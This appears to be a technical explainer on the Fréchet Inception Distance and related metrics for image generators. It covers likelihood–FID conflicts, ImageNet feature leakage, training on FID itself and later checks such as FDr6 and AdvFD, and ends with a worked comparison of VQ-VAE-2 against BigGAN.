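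GANs typically fail by producing too little variety. A generator can lower its loss by producing only images that the discriminator classifies as real, and the original generator loss has no separate term for real images that the generator never produces. Lucic and colleagues tested whether FID detects this lack of variety. They split a ten-class dataset into two parts, kept between one and ten classes in one part, and compared the two, using 50 random subsamples for each number of classes. FID was "extremely sensitive" to the missing classes. *Quality Evaluation of GANs Using Cross Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* found that FID also responds when each class contains fewer distinct images.

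FID responds differently to different kinds of lost variety. In tests by Vashist and colleagues, leaving out half the ImageNet classes raised FID more than filling the set with five copies of each photograph did. Repetition spread evenly across the full range of the data can therefore raise a GAN's FID less than never generating certain objects.

All four faults can raise FID. The mismatch comes mainly from how likelihood training treats them. It strongly rewards pixel detail that may not affect FID, and it only weakly penalizes rare-looking mistakes that appear in most samples, because they add few bits to the loss.

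### One network trained both ways

GANs and likelihood-based models usually differ in architecture as well as in training. A flow lets researchers change the training while keeping the architecture fixed, because it generates an image in one pass, as a GAN's generator does, and also returns an exact likelihood. In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained the same flow, Real NVP, both by maximum likelihood and adversarially. They used CelebA faces at 32 × 32 pixels and handwritten digits from MNIST, and trained versions of the flow with 7, 13 and 19 invertible transformations.

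The adversarial training used a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN). Its discriminator, called a critic, outputs an unbounded number instead of a probability. The difference between the critic's average output on real and generated images approximates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

With maximum likelihood, the deepest flow reached 4.27 bits per dimension on held-out faces. WGAN training gave a worse result than the 8 bits of a uniform density, because all 19,867 held-out faces received low probabilities, not just a few outliers. Yet the WGAN's samples were more coherent as whole faces. The difference was clearest in the shallowest flow, which learned only locally coherent patches under maximum likelihood.

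Danihelka and colleagues traced the bad likelihood to the shape of the learned distribution. The WGAN's output lay on a thin surface in the space of all possible images, with pixels that were too strongly correlated. The density on that surface is so high that the generator's own samples scored −1.12 bits per dimension (the score can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1). Real faces lie off the surface, where the density is close to zero. A GAN's poor likelihood therefore doesn't prove that it has lost any recognizable kind of face.

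Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, added a hybrid objective that trains the generator to minimize the WGAN loss minus a multiple of the log-likelihood. They trained Real NVP on CIFAR-10 and a simpler flow, NICE, on MNIST. They scored the CIFAR-10 samples with the Inception Score and the MNIST samples with the MODE score, a related measure that also compares the class proportions in the samples with those in the real data. Higher is better for both scores, and lower is better for negative log-likelihood (NLL).

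| Training | CIFAR-10, Inception Score | CIFAR-10, bits per dimension | MNIST, MODE score | MNIST, NLL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 2.92 | 3.54 | 7.42 | −3,335 |
| WGAN | 5.76 | 8.53 | 9.24 | −1,604 |
| Hybrid | 3.90 | 4.21 | 9.37 | −3,343 |

On CIFAR-10, switching from likelihood to adversarial training nearly doubled the Inception Score and made the likelihood worse than a uniform guess. During WGAN training, the sample scores improved while the NLL got steadily worse. The NLL worsened as much on the training images as on held-out ones, which indicates that the WGAN was not simply memorizing the training images. But a gain on one measure does not always require a loss on the other. The hybrid scored between the two on CIFAR-10 but beat both on MNIST. Danihelka and colleagues found that their shallowest flow, trained on both losses, produced more coherent faces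 with a likelihood not much worse than before.

The result that casts the most doubt on the sample scores came from a baseline with no neural network. Grover and colleagues centered a Gaussian of the same width on every training image and sampled from the mixture. Narrow Gaussians produced excellent samples and a poor held-out NLL, and wider ones did the reverse. For a range of widths in between, the mixture beat the WGAN on both sample scores and NLL, although its samples were just training images with added noise. A model can therefore beat a GAN on both measures without having learned to make anything new, partly because the GAN's likelihood is so easy to beat.

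Neither experiment reported FID. Lucic and colleagues did, in a comparison of seven kinds of GAN and a VAE with convolutional networks of similar capacity. They tried 100 settings for each model, then retrained the best one 50 times. The VAE had the worst average FID on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Seven GANs | VAE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.7 to 20.3 | 23.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21.5 to 30.7 | 58.7 |
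| CIFAR-10 | 55.2 to 87.1 | 155.7 |
| CelebA | 30.0 to 65.6 | 85.7 |

These results are strong evidence that the training objective can greatly change a sample-based score even when the network stays roughly the same, but much weaker evidence that FID is unfair. The WGAN's faces did look more coherent, and a VAE with blurry output should score badly on a test of realism. To show that FID is biased, researchers would need to compare it with an independent judgement of the images, such as human ratings, and find that it exaggerates or reverses the gap. The experiments are also old and use very small images, and *Flow-GAN* used different optimizer settings for likelihood and adversarial training.

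### FID on images with a known probability

For photographs, nobody can compute the true divergence between data and model, so there is no known correct ranking to check FID against. Betzalel and colleagues therefore drew 100,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels from Image-GPT, an autoregressive model trained on ImageNet, and treated these as the real data. Image-GPT gives the exact probability of every image, so they could estimate both the forward and the reverse KL divergence of another model directly.

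They trained four sizes of PixelSNAIL, an autoregressive model, and two sizes of a VAE on 70,000 of these images, saving a copy of each every five epochs (passes through the training data). They then ranked the copies by each measure and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

FID and the forward KL had a τ of 0.70, so they agreed on about 85% of pairs. FID's τ with the reverse KL was 0.63. The Inception Score did worse, at 0.59 with the forward KL and 0.52 with the reverse. Chong and Forsyth's extrapolation to unlimited images raised FID's τ with the forward KL to 0.81, or agreement on about 90% of pairs, and the clean-fid program raised it to 0.79. Even ordinary FID and clean-fid disagreed on about one pair in fifteen, although they apply the same formula.

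FID and the KL divergences disagree mostly about models of similar quality. After 15 to 20 epochs, both KL divergences changed slowly, but FID kept fluctuating between checkpoints. Betzalel and colleagues conclude that FID captures the broad trend but is unsuitable for fine comparisons.

The two KL divergences agreed with each other (τ = 0.89) more than either agreed with FID, even though they penalize opposite mistakes. All these models were trained by maximum likelihood, or a bound on it, and among such models coverage and sample quality seem to improve together. Coverage and sample quality conflicted sharply in the WGAN experiments, but only when the objective changed.

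The test cannot include GANs, because they do not provide a likelihood. It supports using FID to compare likelihood-based models, except when the differences between them are small, but it does not show whether FID is reliable for comparing a GAN with one of them. The test may also make FID look slightly more reliable than it is on photographs. Betzalel and colleagues projected the Inception features onto 1,000 random directions and tested whether the results followed a Gaussian. The features of the synthetic images came much closer to passing than those of real ImageNet photographs, perhaps because a neural network made the images. Since FID summarizes features by their mean and covariance, it would lose less information on this dataset than on photographs.

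### The same conflict inside diffusion models

Diffusion models show the conflict between likelihood and FID without any discriminator, which makes them a cleaner test of the objective. Their loss is a weighted sum of errors over many noise levels, and the designer chooses the weights. Song and colleagues proved that one weighting makes the loss an upper bound on the forward KL, apart from a constant. Training with it improved likelihood across several datasets and architectures, "with only slight degradation" of FID.

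Kim, Shin and colleagues (2021) isolated the cause in *Soft Truncation* by training one architecture on CIFAR-10 four times, changing only the smallest noise level that training covered. They computed FID using 10,000 images.

| Smallest noise level | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.95 | 6.95 |
| 0.001 | 3.04 | 7.04 |
| 0.0001 | 2.99 | 8.17 |
| 0.00001 | 2.97 | 8.29 |

FID worsens as likelihood improves, but not in proportion. The first reduction in noise brought nearly all the gain in likelihood and raised FID by 0.09. The second improved likelihood by only 0.05 bits and raised FID by 1.13.

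Kim and colleagues attribute this to the uneven loss. The smallest noise levels dominate the likelihood bound, so a network that trains on them has less opportunity to learn the large ones, where the overall content of an image takes shape. To test this, they used three of the networks to remove the heavy noise, then finished all the images with the same network. The FID scores were 6.84, 8.04 and 8.29, nearly the same differences as before. Since the final steps were identical, the worse scores must have come from the heavy-noise steps.

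Changing the weights can have a far larger effect. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) lists published CIFAR-10 results for W-PCDM, a cascaded diffusion model, under two weightings. The weighting designed for likelihood gave 2.35 bits per dimension and an FID of 6.23. The one designed for image quality lowered the FID to 2.42 but gave 10.31 bits per dimension, which is worse than guessing every pixel value at random.

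The conflict between likelihood and image quality is not inevitable, however. Esfandiari and colleagues combined two pretrained diffusion models, EDM, trained for image quality, and VDM, trained for likelihood, by switching between them during sampling. EDM removes the heavy noise, and VDM removes the last, almost imperceptible noise.

| Model | CIFAR-10, bits per dimension | CIFAR-10, FID | ImageNet 32 × 32, bits per dimension | ImageNet 32 × 32, FID |
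|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 3.21 | 2.02 | 4.04 | 7.38 |
| VDM | 2.64 | 9.37 | 3.72 | 9.85 |
| EDM, then VDM | 2.63 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 6.58 |

The combination matches or beats the better model in every column. They chose the switching point separately for each dataset after trying about ten, so the small improvements are weak evidence, but the main result does not depend on them. Part of VDM's poor FID also comes from the sampling method, since its original paper reported 7.41 on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.37 here.

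On CIFAR-10, replacing EDM's last steps with VDM's lowers the negative log-likelihood by 0.58 bits per dimension, or about 1,780 bits per image, without changing FID. In the mixture described by Theis and colleagues, replacing 99% of the samples with noise reduced the log-likelihood by less than 7 bits per image.

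## Checking whether a model was trained on the features FID uses

Apart from the choice of objective, a generator's FID score can improve because the generator learned from a classifier similar to the one FID uses, an effect researchers call leakage. FID uses features from Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and many generators are trained with another ImageNet classifier, inside a discriminator, in a perceptual loss or for guidance. Classifiers trained on the same photographs and labels respond to similar features, so these generators can match real images on Inception features more closely than the quality of their images warrants.

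### Which parts of a picture affect FID

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) begin *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* with the observation that Inception features are close to class predictions. The last layer of Inception-v3 computes each class score as a weighted sum of the 2,048 features plus a constant. If the features of a set of images have mean μ and covariance Σ, the class scores have mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights and b is the vector of constants. Two sets of images with the same feature mean and covariance therefore also have the same class-score mean and covariance.

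FID applies only to sets of images. To find which parts of a single image affect it, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more image, and calculated how small changes in that image's features would change FID. Inception-v3 computes each feature as an 8 × 8 grid of values across the image, then averages the grid. The researchers took the derivative of FID with respect to every value in each grid and averaged the squares to get a weight for that feature. They then added up the 2,048 weighted grids and enlarged the result to the size of the image, which gave a heat map of the regions that affect FID most.

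For faces generated by StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, the hottest regions of the heat maps usually lay outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception-v3 classifies a portrait by whatever else it detects, such as "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard", and the heat maps highlighted these objects. For cats, which have several ImageNet classes, the maps covered the animals much better, although objects in the background still contributed. To check the maps, the researchers added noise to either the half of the pixels marked as important or the other half, and FID rose more when the noise was in the important half.

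### Lowering FID without changing the generator

If FID depends so much on ImageNet classes, matching the class distribution of real images should lower it even without changing the generator. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this with StyleGAN2. They counted how many of 50,000 real faces Inception-v3 assigned to each class, then generated faces and discarded any whose class had already reached its count. This gave the generated faces the same histogram of top classifications as the real ones and lowered FID from 5.30 to 4.70. On four other datasets, FID fell by 8% to 11%.

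A second method lowered FID much further. They generated 250,000 faces, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimize the FID of the weighted set. They then drew 50,000 faces using these weights as probabilities, which brought FID down to 1.78.

To find out whether the selected faces were better, they recomputed the Fréchet distance with three other networks. ResNet-50 is also an ImageNet classifier. SwAV learned from images without labels, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. The raw values are not comparable between networks, but the percentage changes are:

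| Features | Random faces | Matched histogram | Weighted selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 5.30 | 4.70 (−11.3%) | 1.78 (−66.4%) |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 5.59 (−8.5%) | 3.85 (−37.0%) |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.41 (−0.7%) | 1.24 (−12.7%) |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.74 (−0.7%) | 2.64 (−4.3%) |

The large gains appear only with the two networks trained on ImageNet labels. The tenth of the faces with the smallest weights and the tenth with the largest contained clean and distorted faces in about equal proportions, so the selection did not work by removing bad pictures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the images may have improved slightly, which would fit the small reductions under SwAV and CLIP.

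Most of the effect came from a few classes per image. Matching only which classes ranked highest for each face, and in what combinations, lowered FID sharply, while matching classes from the middle of the ranking lowered it much less. Changing the formula doesn't avoid the problem. Kernel Inception Distance, which compares the same features without fitting Gaussians, also fell, by 87.5%, under the weighted selection.

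The 66% is close to a worst case, because the selection minimized FID itself and chose from five times as many images as were needed. An ordinary generator would reproduce the frequency of seat belts in portraits only if something caused it to, and using an ImageNet classifier in its training could do that.

### FastGAN against StyleGAN2

Projected GANs have such a classifier. Their discriminator judges the features that a pretrained network computes from images, rather than the pixels themselves. Sauer and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2021, found that the design improved FID dramatically. But in their own study of human preferences, a Projected FastGAN tended to produce worse and less varied faces than StyleGAN2.

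Kynkäänniemi and colleagues repeated the comparison on FFHQ with StyleGAN2 and a FastGAN whose discriminator used EfficientNet, another ImageNet classifier. The two models had roughly equal FID and similar recall, a measure of how much of the real variety the samples cover, but FastGAN's faces had many more distortions. With CLIP features in place of Inception features, StyleGAN2's Fréchet distance was about 40% lower than FastGAN's, in agreement with the human raters.

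The case shows that two GANs can tie on FID even when people clearly prefer one of them, and leakage is the likely explanation. But the comparison doesn't measure how much the leakage lowered FID, because FastGAN and StyleGAN2 also differ in architecture. A cleaner experiment would be to train the same GAN with and without the pretrained discriminator and have people rate both versions.

Other papers have found similar disagreements. In *BRICS* (2023), a Projected GAN had the best FID and the best Inception Score of all the methods compared, but the worst Fréchet distance on CLIP features. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) includes a check on D2O-F, a one-step generator made from a pretrained diffusion model, because a discriminator pretrained on ImageNet might have leaked features to it. The comparison is with SiD, another one-step generator derived from a diffusion model:

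| Dataset | FID, SiD | FID, D2O-F | CLIP version, SiD | CLIP version, D2O-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.92 | 1.56 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| FFHQ | 1.55 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| AFHQv2 (animal faces) | 1.62 | 1.24 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet | 1.52 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

The paper concludes that leakage does not explain D2O-F's results. That is convincing for animal faces and ImageNet, where both FID and its CLIP version improve. On human faces, however, FID falls by almost half and the CLIP version doesn't change, which is the pattern leakage would produce.

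### Data selection, guidance and perceptual losses

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that the same thing can happen when an ImageNet classifier is used to choose the training images or during sampling. In their histogram experiment, they measured an effect of about 10% from selecting among finished samples. It is only plausible that choosing the training images with a classifier affects FID through leakage.

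Classifier guidance uses a classifier to push generated images towards the requested class. In *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025), further training with an extra loss from an ImageNet classifier lowered a one-step generator's FID from 3.98 to 2.54. For ADM, Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model, guiding the sampling with a classifier lowers FID from 10.94 to 4.59.

These figures measure the whole effect of guidance, and leakage may be only a small part of it. SiT-XL's published FID falls from 8.30 to 2.06 with classifier-free guidance, which needs no classifier because it compares the generator's own predictions with and without the class label. Classifier guidance on ImageNet also arguably isn't leakage at all, because the classifier in *Adversarial Flow Models* learned from the same labelled photographs as the generator, and getting the class right is part of the task. The leakage objection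 is stronger for faces, where the ImageNet classes are irrelevant to the task.

Perceptual losses also have a large measured effect on FID. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026), which introduced the pMF models, compared training with and without them on ImageNet. With squared error alone, the smallest model reached an FID of 9.56. A perceptual loss based on VGG improved this to 5.62, and a further variant based on ConvNeXt-V2, a more recent network, improved it to 3.53. Nobody has measured how much of this gain comes from leakage, though some of it must be genuine because a perceptual loss reduces blur. The same uncertainty applies to the many systems whose tokenizers use a perceptual loss.

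### FID as an extra loss

A model can also be trained on FID itself, since every step of the formula is differentiable, but the computation is slow. In *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020) needed about 12 seconds to compute FID for a batch of 128 images, nearly all of it spent on the square root of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. That is too long to repeat at each of 100,000 training steps.

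They avoided the large matrix. The formula needs only the trace of √(Σ₁Σ₂), which equals the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of Σ₁Σ₂. With 128 generated images, Σ₂ can be written as CCᵀ, where each column of C holds one image's features minus the mean across the generated images, suitably scaled. The non-zero eigenvalues of Σ₁CCᵀ equal those of CᵀΣ₁C, a 128 × 128 matrix. This cut the calculation to 0.23 seconds with no approximation.

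Mathiasen and Hvilshøj then trained three GANs with and without FID as an additional loss, three times each. They optimized FID against training images and reported it against validation images:

| GAN and dataset | FID, normal training | FID, with FID in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| SNGAN, CIFAR-10 | 21.81 | 11.48 |
| DCGAN, CelebA | 15.67 | 11.03 |
| SAGAN, ImageNet | 129.48 | 97.64 |

With this loss, SNGAN beat the published CIFAR-10 FID scores of two newer GANs with better architectures, SAGAN (13.4) and BigGAN (14.73). A reader who saw only the scores would have concluded that SNGAN had the better design.

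It is less clear whether the pictures improved. When Mathiasen and Hvilshøj continued training a BigGAN on FID alone, a beakless bird gained something like a beak and a headless dog gained a head, but some dogs gained two heads. They attribute this to the first term of the FID formula. If one feature responds to heads, matching its average encourages the right total number of heads across the images, but not one head per dog.

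They also trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on FID and likelihood together, and its samples developed unrealistic artefacts. SNGAN's samples showed these artefacts only when the researchers removed its discriminator after 1,000 steps. They suspect that a discriminator learns to recognize and penalize such artefacts. If so, FID training may do more visible damage to a likelihood-based model than to a GAN. Because anyone could now optimize FID directly, they asked others to mark models trained on FID in their names, for example with the subscript "FID".

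### FD-loss and the definition of FDr6

A batch of 128 images gives a very poor estimate of FID. Training on that estimate was enough to improve GANs with scores above 15, but not stronger models. In April 2026, Yang and colleagues tried training pMF-B, the smallest pMF model, on FID estimated from batches of 1,024, and its FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84. If the 1/N rule holds for so few images, sampling error alone would add about 40 points at this batch size.

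Their method, FD-loss, uses many images to estimate the statistics but only the current batch to compute gradients. The first of its two versions keeps a queue of features from recently generated images. Each step adds the new batch's features, removes the oldest ones and computes the Fréchet distance for the whole queue, treating everything except the new batch as constant. A queue of 50,000 brought pMF-B to an FID of 0.89. A queue of 500,000 gave a worse FID of 1.22 because many of its features came from outdated versions of the generator.

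The second version stores no features and keeps only moving averages. If m is the mean of the features and S the average of their products in pairs, each step updates

m ← βm + (1 − β)m_batch

S ← βS + (1 − β)S_batch

and recovers the covariance as S − mmᵀ. With β = 0.999, pMF-B reached 0.81. FD-loss is a short second phase of training for a finished model, and it needs no discriminator and no real images beyond their precomputed statistics.

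After longer training on Inception features, nine models from three families had FIDs between 0.72 and 0.79. Vashist and colleagues also scored 50,000 real training photographs, drawn evenly from all classes, and got 0.76, so by FID the models' images are about as good as real photographs.

To check this against other features, Yang and colleagues defined a ratio for each feature network:

FDr = FD(generated images, training set) / FD(validation photographs, training set)

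The ratio is 1 for real validation photographs by definition, which puts networks with very different raw distances on one scale. FDr6, for which lower is better, is the average of this ratio over six networks: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 (trained without labels), MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images), and SigLIP2 and CLIP (both trained to match images with captions).

FDr6 is an unweighted average of ratios from six networks, so the networks with the largest ratios dominate it. For pMF-B before FD-loss, the ratios range from 1.93 to 31.03. SigLIP2 and CLIP contribute two thirds of the total, and Inception-v3 contributes about 2%. FDr6 is therefore close to an independent check on FID, but it does not reflect the six networks equally. Like FID, it compares only means and covariances.

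By this measure, training on Inception features had opposite effects on two kinds of model. pMF-B improved on both scores, from 3.31 to 0.77 in FID and from 13.70 to 10.66 in FDr6. JiT-B's FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76, but its FDr6 worsened from 15.65 to 22.48. The larger models in each family followed the same pattern, and the separate ratios show where the difference arose:

| Feature network | JiT-H before | JiT-H after | pMF-H before | pMF-H after |
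|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.18 | 0.43 | 1.37 | 0.43 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 2.52 | 1.92 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| CLIP | 20.40 | 19.44 | 11.68 | 10.27 |
| DINOv2 | 4.28 | 5.39 | 5.43 | 3.58 |
| MAE | 5.65 | 13.21 | 6.25 | 3.42 |
| SigLIP2 | 11.91 | 20.70 | 15.33 | 10.81 |
| FDr6 | 7.66 | 10.18 | 6.87 | 4.86 |

JiT-H's scores improved clearly on the two networks trained with ImageNet labels, which include ConvNeXt-v2 because the version used here finished its training on those labels. The scores barely improved on CLIP and got worse on the other three networks. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they selected faces.

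The JiT models' FDr6 may also have suffered because they lost sampling steps. They used up to 200 passes through the network before FD-loss and only one afterwards, whereas pMF used one throughout. Without further training, a one-pass JiT-L has an FID of 291.59 and an FDr6 of 214.75, so training on Inception features undid most of the damage under other features too. But a one-pass JiT model need not have an FDr6 as high as 22. JiT-B trained on SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE features together also generates in one pass, and it has an FID of 1.00 and an FDr6 of 5.53. Inception features alone evidently leave out much of what a one-step model needs to learn.

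Perceptual losses may also affect these ratios. Before FD-loss, pMF-L and JiT-L have similar ratios on Inception-v3 (1.62 and 1.54), DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP2. On ConvNeXt-v2, however, pMF-L does much better, with a ratio of 1.36 against 3.49 for JiT-L, and pMF was trained with a perceptual loss that used ConvNeXt features. pMF-L also leads on CLIP, so that loss cannot be the only difference between the two models.

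Yang and colleagues stress-tested the Inception-based scores by optimizing them with a learning rate 100 times larger. The resulting pMF-B had an FID of 2.09, slightly better than SiT-XL's 2.12, but its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and its FDr6 was 50.66.

Training on other features can make FID misleading in the opposite direction. Training pMF-B on SigLIP2 features raised its FID from 3.31 to 7.71 but lowered its FDr6 to 5.85, and its objects looked better formed than those of the model trained on Inception features. The ratio on CLIP features, which were not used in training, fell from 23.30 to 10.84, compared with 21.07 after training on Inception features.

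In these experiments, each version trained on a single network's features scored best on that network. Training a model on DINOv2 features would make a DINOv2-based score unreliable, just as training on Inception features makes FID unreliable. FDr6 has the same problem because the best FD-loss models trained on three of its six networks, which is partly why Yang and colleagues ran a human preference study.

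### What happens when the training continues

Four months later, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what they call "Fréchet hacking" in *AdvFD*, where the optimized score keeps improving but the images or the scores on other networks do not. They froze pMF-B and learned a single noise pattern to add to all of its images, only to lower FID. The noise was plainly visible, but FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. They also continued FD-loss training of JiT-B on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its ratio on Inception-v3 improved by 29.4% while its ratio on CLIP worsened by 8.5%. The number of passes was the same throughout, so the lost steps cannot explain why the two ratios moved in opposite directions.

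They blame the fixed feature networks, which don't penalize errors they cannot detect. They add another network, which starts as a copy of Inception-v3 and keeps training to maximize the Fréchet distance between real and generated images while the generator trains to minimize it. Multiplying all features by c multiplies the distance by c², so this network could increase the distance just by enlarging its outputs. To prevent that, they normalize the features so that those of real images always have mean zero and the identity matrix as their covariance.

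The table gives their results for JiT-B. The last column averages the ratios for ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP, the three networks in FDr6 that none of these versions used as a fixed training target.

| Training | FID | FDr6 | Three unused networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss on SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| The same, for as much computing time as AdvFD | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
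| With an extra network, frozen | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
| With an extra network that keeps learning (AdvFD) | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

Neither more training nor an extra fixed network helped, so the gain comes from the learning. Adding an ordinary patch-based discriminator to FD-loss was less useful, as it lowered FID to 0.90 but raised the average score across the three unused networks to 8.90. AdvFD helped pMF-H much less, lowering its FDr6 from 1.89 to 1.74.

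AdvFD also turns JiT into a hybrid, because the extra network trains against the generator.

### What to look for in a paper

Models other than GANs can also take any of these routes. FastGAN took in ImageNet features through its discriminator, ADM through guidance and pMF through a perceptual loss, while Glow was trained directly on FID. An autoregressive model can inherit such features from its tokenizer. StyleGAN2, which FID undervalued in the comparison of faces, is a GAN. Whether a model is a GAN is therefore only partial evidence of whether it was trained on the features FID uses. In their tables, some papers list separately the models that used such features.

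Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following a single training run, and generally sound for tuning a model's settings. Their warning concerns comparisons between models with different architectures or training, where one may reproduce the irrelevant classes better. For such a comparison, the training details should answer these questions:

- **Which pretrained networks contributed to the loss?** They may sit in the discriminator, in a perceptual loss or in the tokenizer. What matters most is whether they learned from ImageNet labels.
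- **Did a classifier select anything?** It may have filtered the training images, guided the sampling or discarded finished samples.
- **Did the model train on FID or another Fréchet distance?** If so, a score on the same features says little about its pictures. A weaker form is choosing the checkpoint by FID, as *Adversarial Flow Models* does when it reports each model at the epoch with its best score.
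- **Does the paper report results without the pretrained network?** The difference gives an upper limit for the leakage from that network, provided nothing else changed.
- **Is there a second score on features that the model didn't train on and that didn't come from ImageNet labels?** The ranking of the models, or the percentage gap between them, should be similar to that under FID.

The last check takes little work. *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models* (2023) introduced a compression method that improved FID. To check whether the improvement merely reflected alignment with ImageNet classes, the paper recomputed the scores on two photograph collections with SwAV features, and the improvement remained.

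## A worked case: VQ-VAE-2 against BigGAN

VQ-VAE-2 and BigGAN-deep were two of the best ImageNet generators of 2019, but on 256 × 256 pixel images VQ-VAE-2 had an FID of about 30 and BigGAN-deep had one of about 7. Neither used a pretrained classifier in training, so leakage does not explain the gap. Researchers also scored both systems' images in several other ways, which helps separate real faults in the images from quirks of FID.

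### The two systems

Razavi and colleagues designed VQ-VAE-2's tokenizer with two grids of codes, a smaller one for overall shapes and a larger one for local detail such as texture. To generate an image of a given class, one autoregressive model draws the smaller grid's 1,024 codes, and another draws the larger grid's 4,096 codes based on those. The decoder, which was trained on squared error without a discriminator, then produces all the pixels in one pass. Both autoregressive models predicted validation images almost exactly as well as training images, so they had not just memorized their examples.

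BigGAN is a GAN that generates images of a requested class. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) got much of their improvement over earlier GANs from scale. Raising the number of images per training step from 256 to 2,048 lowered the FID of an earlier GAN from 18.65 to 12.39 at 128 × 128 pixels. BigGAN-deep, a version with four times as many layers, feeds 128 random numbers and the class label into every block of its generator.

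BigGAN also has a setting called truncation, which anyone can change after training. The program redraws any random input that lies too far from zero, so the generator works only with typical inputs. This improves individual images but makes them more alike.

### FID with and without selection

Brock and colleagues reported an FID of 6.9 for BigGAN-deep without truncation. Truncating until the Inception Score peaked worsened the FID to 27, because the samples lost so much variety.

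Later measurements confirmed the gap between the two systems but not the exact scores. Nash, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Images with Sparse Representations*, got 31.11 for VQ-VAE-2 and 6.59 for BigGAN-deep. Ravuri and Vinyals got 38.05 for VQ-VAE-2 and, with mild truncation, 7.42 for BigGAN-deep. The two teams, both at DeepMind, differed by about seven points on VQ-VAE-2, presumably because their pipelines or samples differed.

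VQ-VAE-2 has no truncation setting, so Razavi and colleagues used classifier-based rejection sampling instead. They generated extra images, used an ImageNet classifier to estimate the probability that each belonged to the requested class, and discarded those with low probabilities. This lowered VQ-VAE-2's FID from about 30 to about 10. *MaskGIT* (2022) later used the same method and kept only one image in twenty.

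An FID of 10 is not comparable with BigGAN-deep's 7, though the scores are close, because only the 10 was measured on selected images. Razavi and colleagues found that rejection sampling also helped BigGAN-deep, more than truncation did. Selecting images with an ImageNet classifier can also lower FID without improving the images, because FID uses features from a network trained on ImageNet labels. Images that a classifier recognises easily are probably better on average, but how much of the 20-point gain reflects better images is unknown, because they did not repeat the measurement with features from a network trained without those labels.

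### Reconstructing real photographs

In the most informative test, Razavi and colleagues passed real photographs through VQ-VAE-2's encoder and decoder and computed FID on the reconstructions instead of on generated images. They expected about 2 and got about 10. They presumably expected about 2 rather than 0 because they compared the reconstructions with photographs other than the originals. Ravuri and Vinyals ran the same test and got 8.69, compared with 2.47 for the original photographs.

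If VQ-VAE-2's autoregressive models were perfect, they would draw codes as often as those codes occur for real photographs. The decoder would then produce images with the same statistics as the reconstructions, and the FID would be about 10. Better autoregressive models alone therefore could not have enabled VQ-VAE-2 to match BigGAN-deep's FID. Selecting among the samples could in principle push the score below 10, because it changes their statistics.

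Razavi and colleagues blame the Inception network's sensitivity to slight blur and other small changes. Ravuri and Vinyals call the reconstructions "nearly identical" to the originals and consider it an egregious failure that BigGAN-deep's samples score better on FID. This result is the best evidence in the comparison that FID is unfair to VQ-VAE-2, because the reconstructions keep the objects and variety of the real photographs. But "nearly identical" is Ravuri and Vinyals's impression, not the result of a test with viewers, and blur is a real fault.

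The decoder also cannot account for the whole FID of 30. FID is a squared distance, so its parts do not add up, but its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two sets of images is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. The samples are √30, or about 5.5, from the real photographs, and the reconstructions are √10, or about 3.2, from the photographs. The samples must therefore be at least 2.3 from the reconstructions, which corresponds to an FID of about 5. That part comes from the autoregressive models, not the decoder.

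### FID*: reconstructions as the reference set

Razavi and colleagues measured that remaining distance directly with a score they call FID*, which is ordinary FID computed against reconstructions instead of original photographs. Generated images and reference images then come from the same decoder and share its blur, so the score measures only how well the autoregressive models have learned the codes. Razavi and colleagues report that the samples are much closer to the real data under FID* than under FID.

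However, FID* cannot detect a bad decoder. A decoder that turned every code into the same grey square would make the samples and the reconstructions identical, giving a perfect FID* of 0. BigGAN-deep has no equivalent score because it has no encoder and so cannot reconstruct a photograph. FID* helps developers decide which half of a two-stage system to improve, but comparing VQ-VAE-2's FID* with BigGAN-deep's FID would ignore the visible faults that VQ-VAE-2's decoder introduces while still counting BigGAN-deep's.

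### Precision and recall

Razavi and colleagues also compared the two models on precision, the share of generated images that fall close to real ones in feature space, and recall, the share of real images that fall close to generated ones. VQ-VAE-2 had "slightly lower" precision than BigGAN-deep but higher recall. They tested VQ-VAE-2 at several rejection rates and BigGAN-deep at several levels of truncation.

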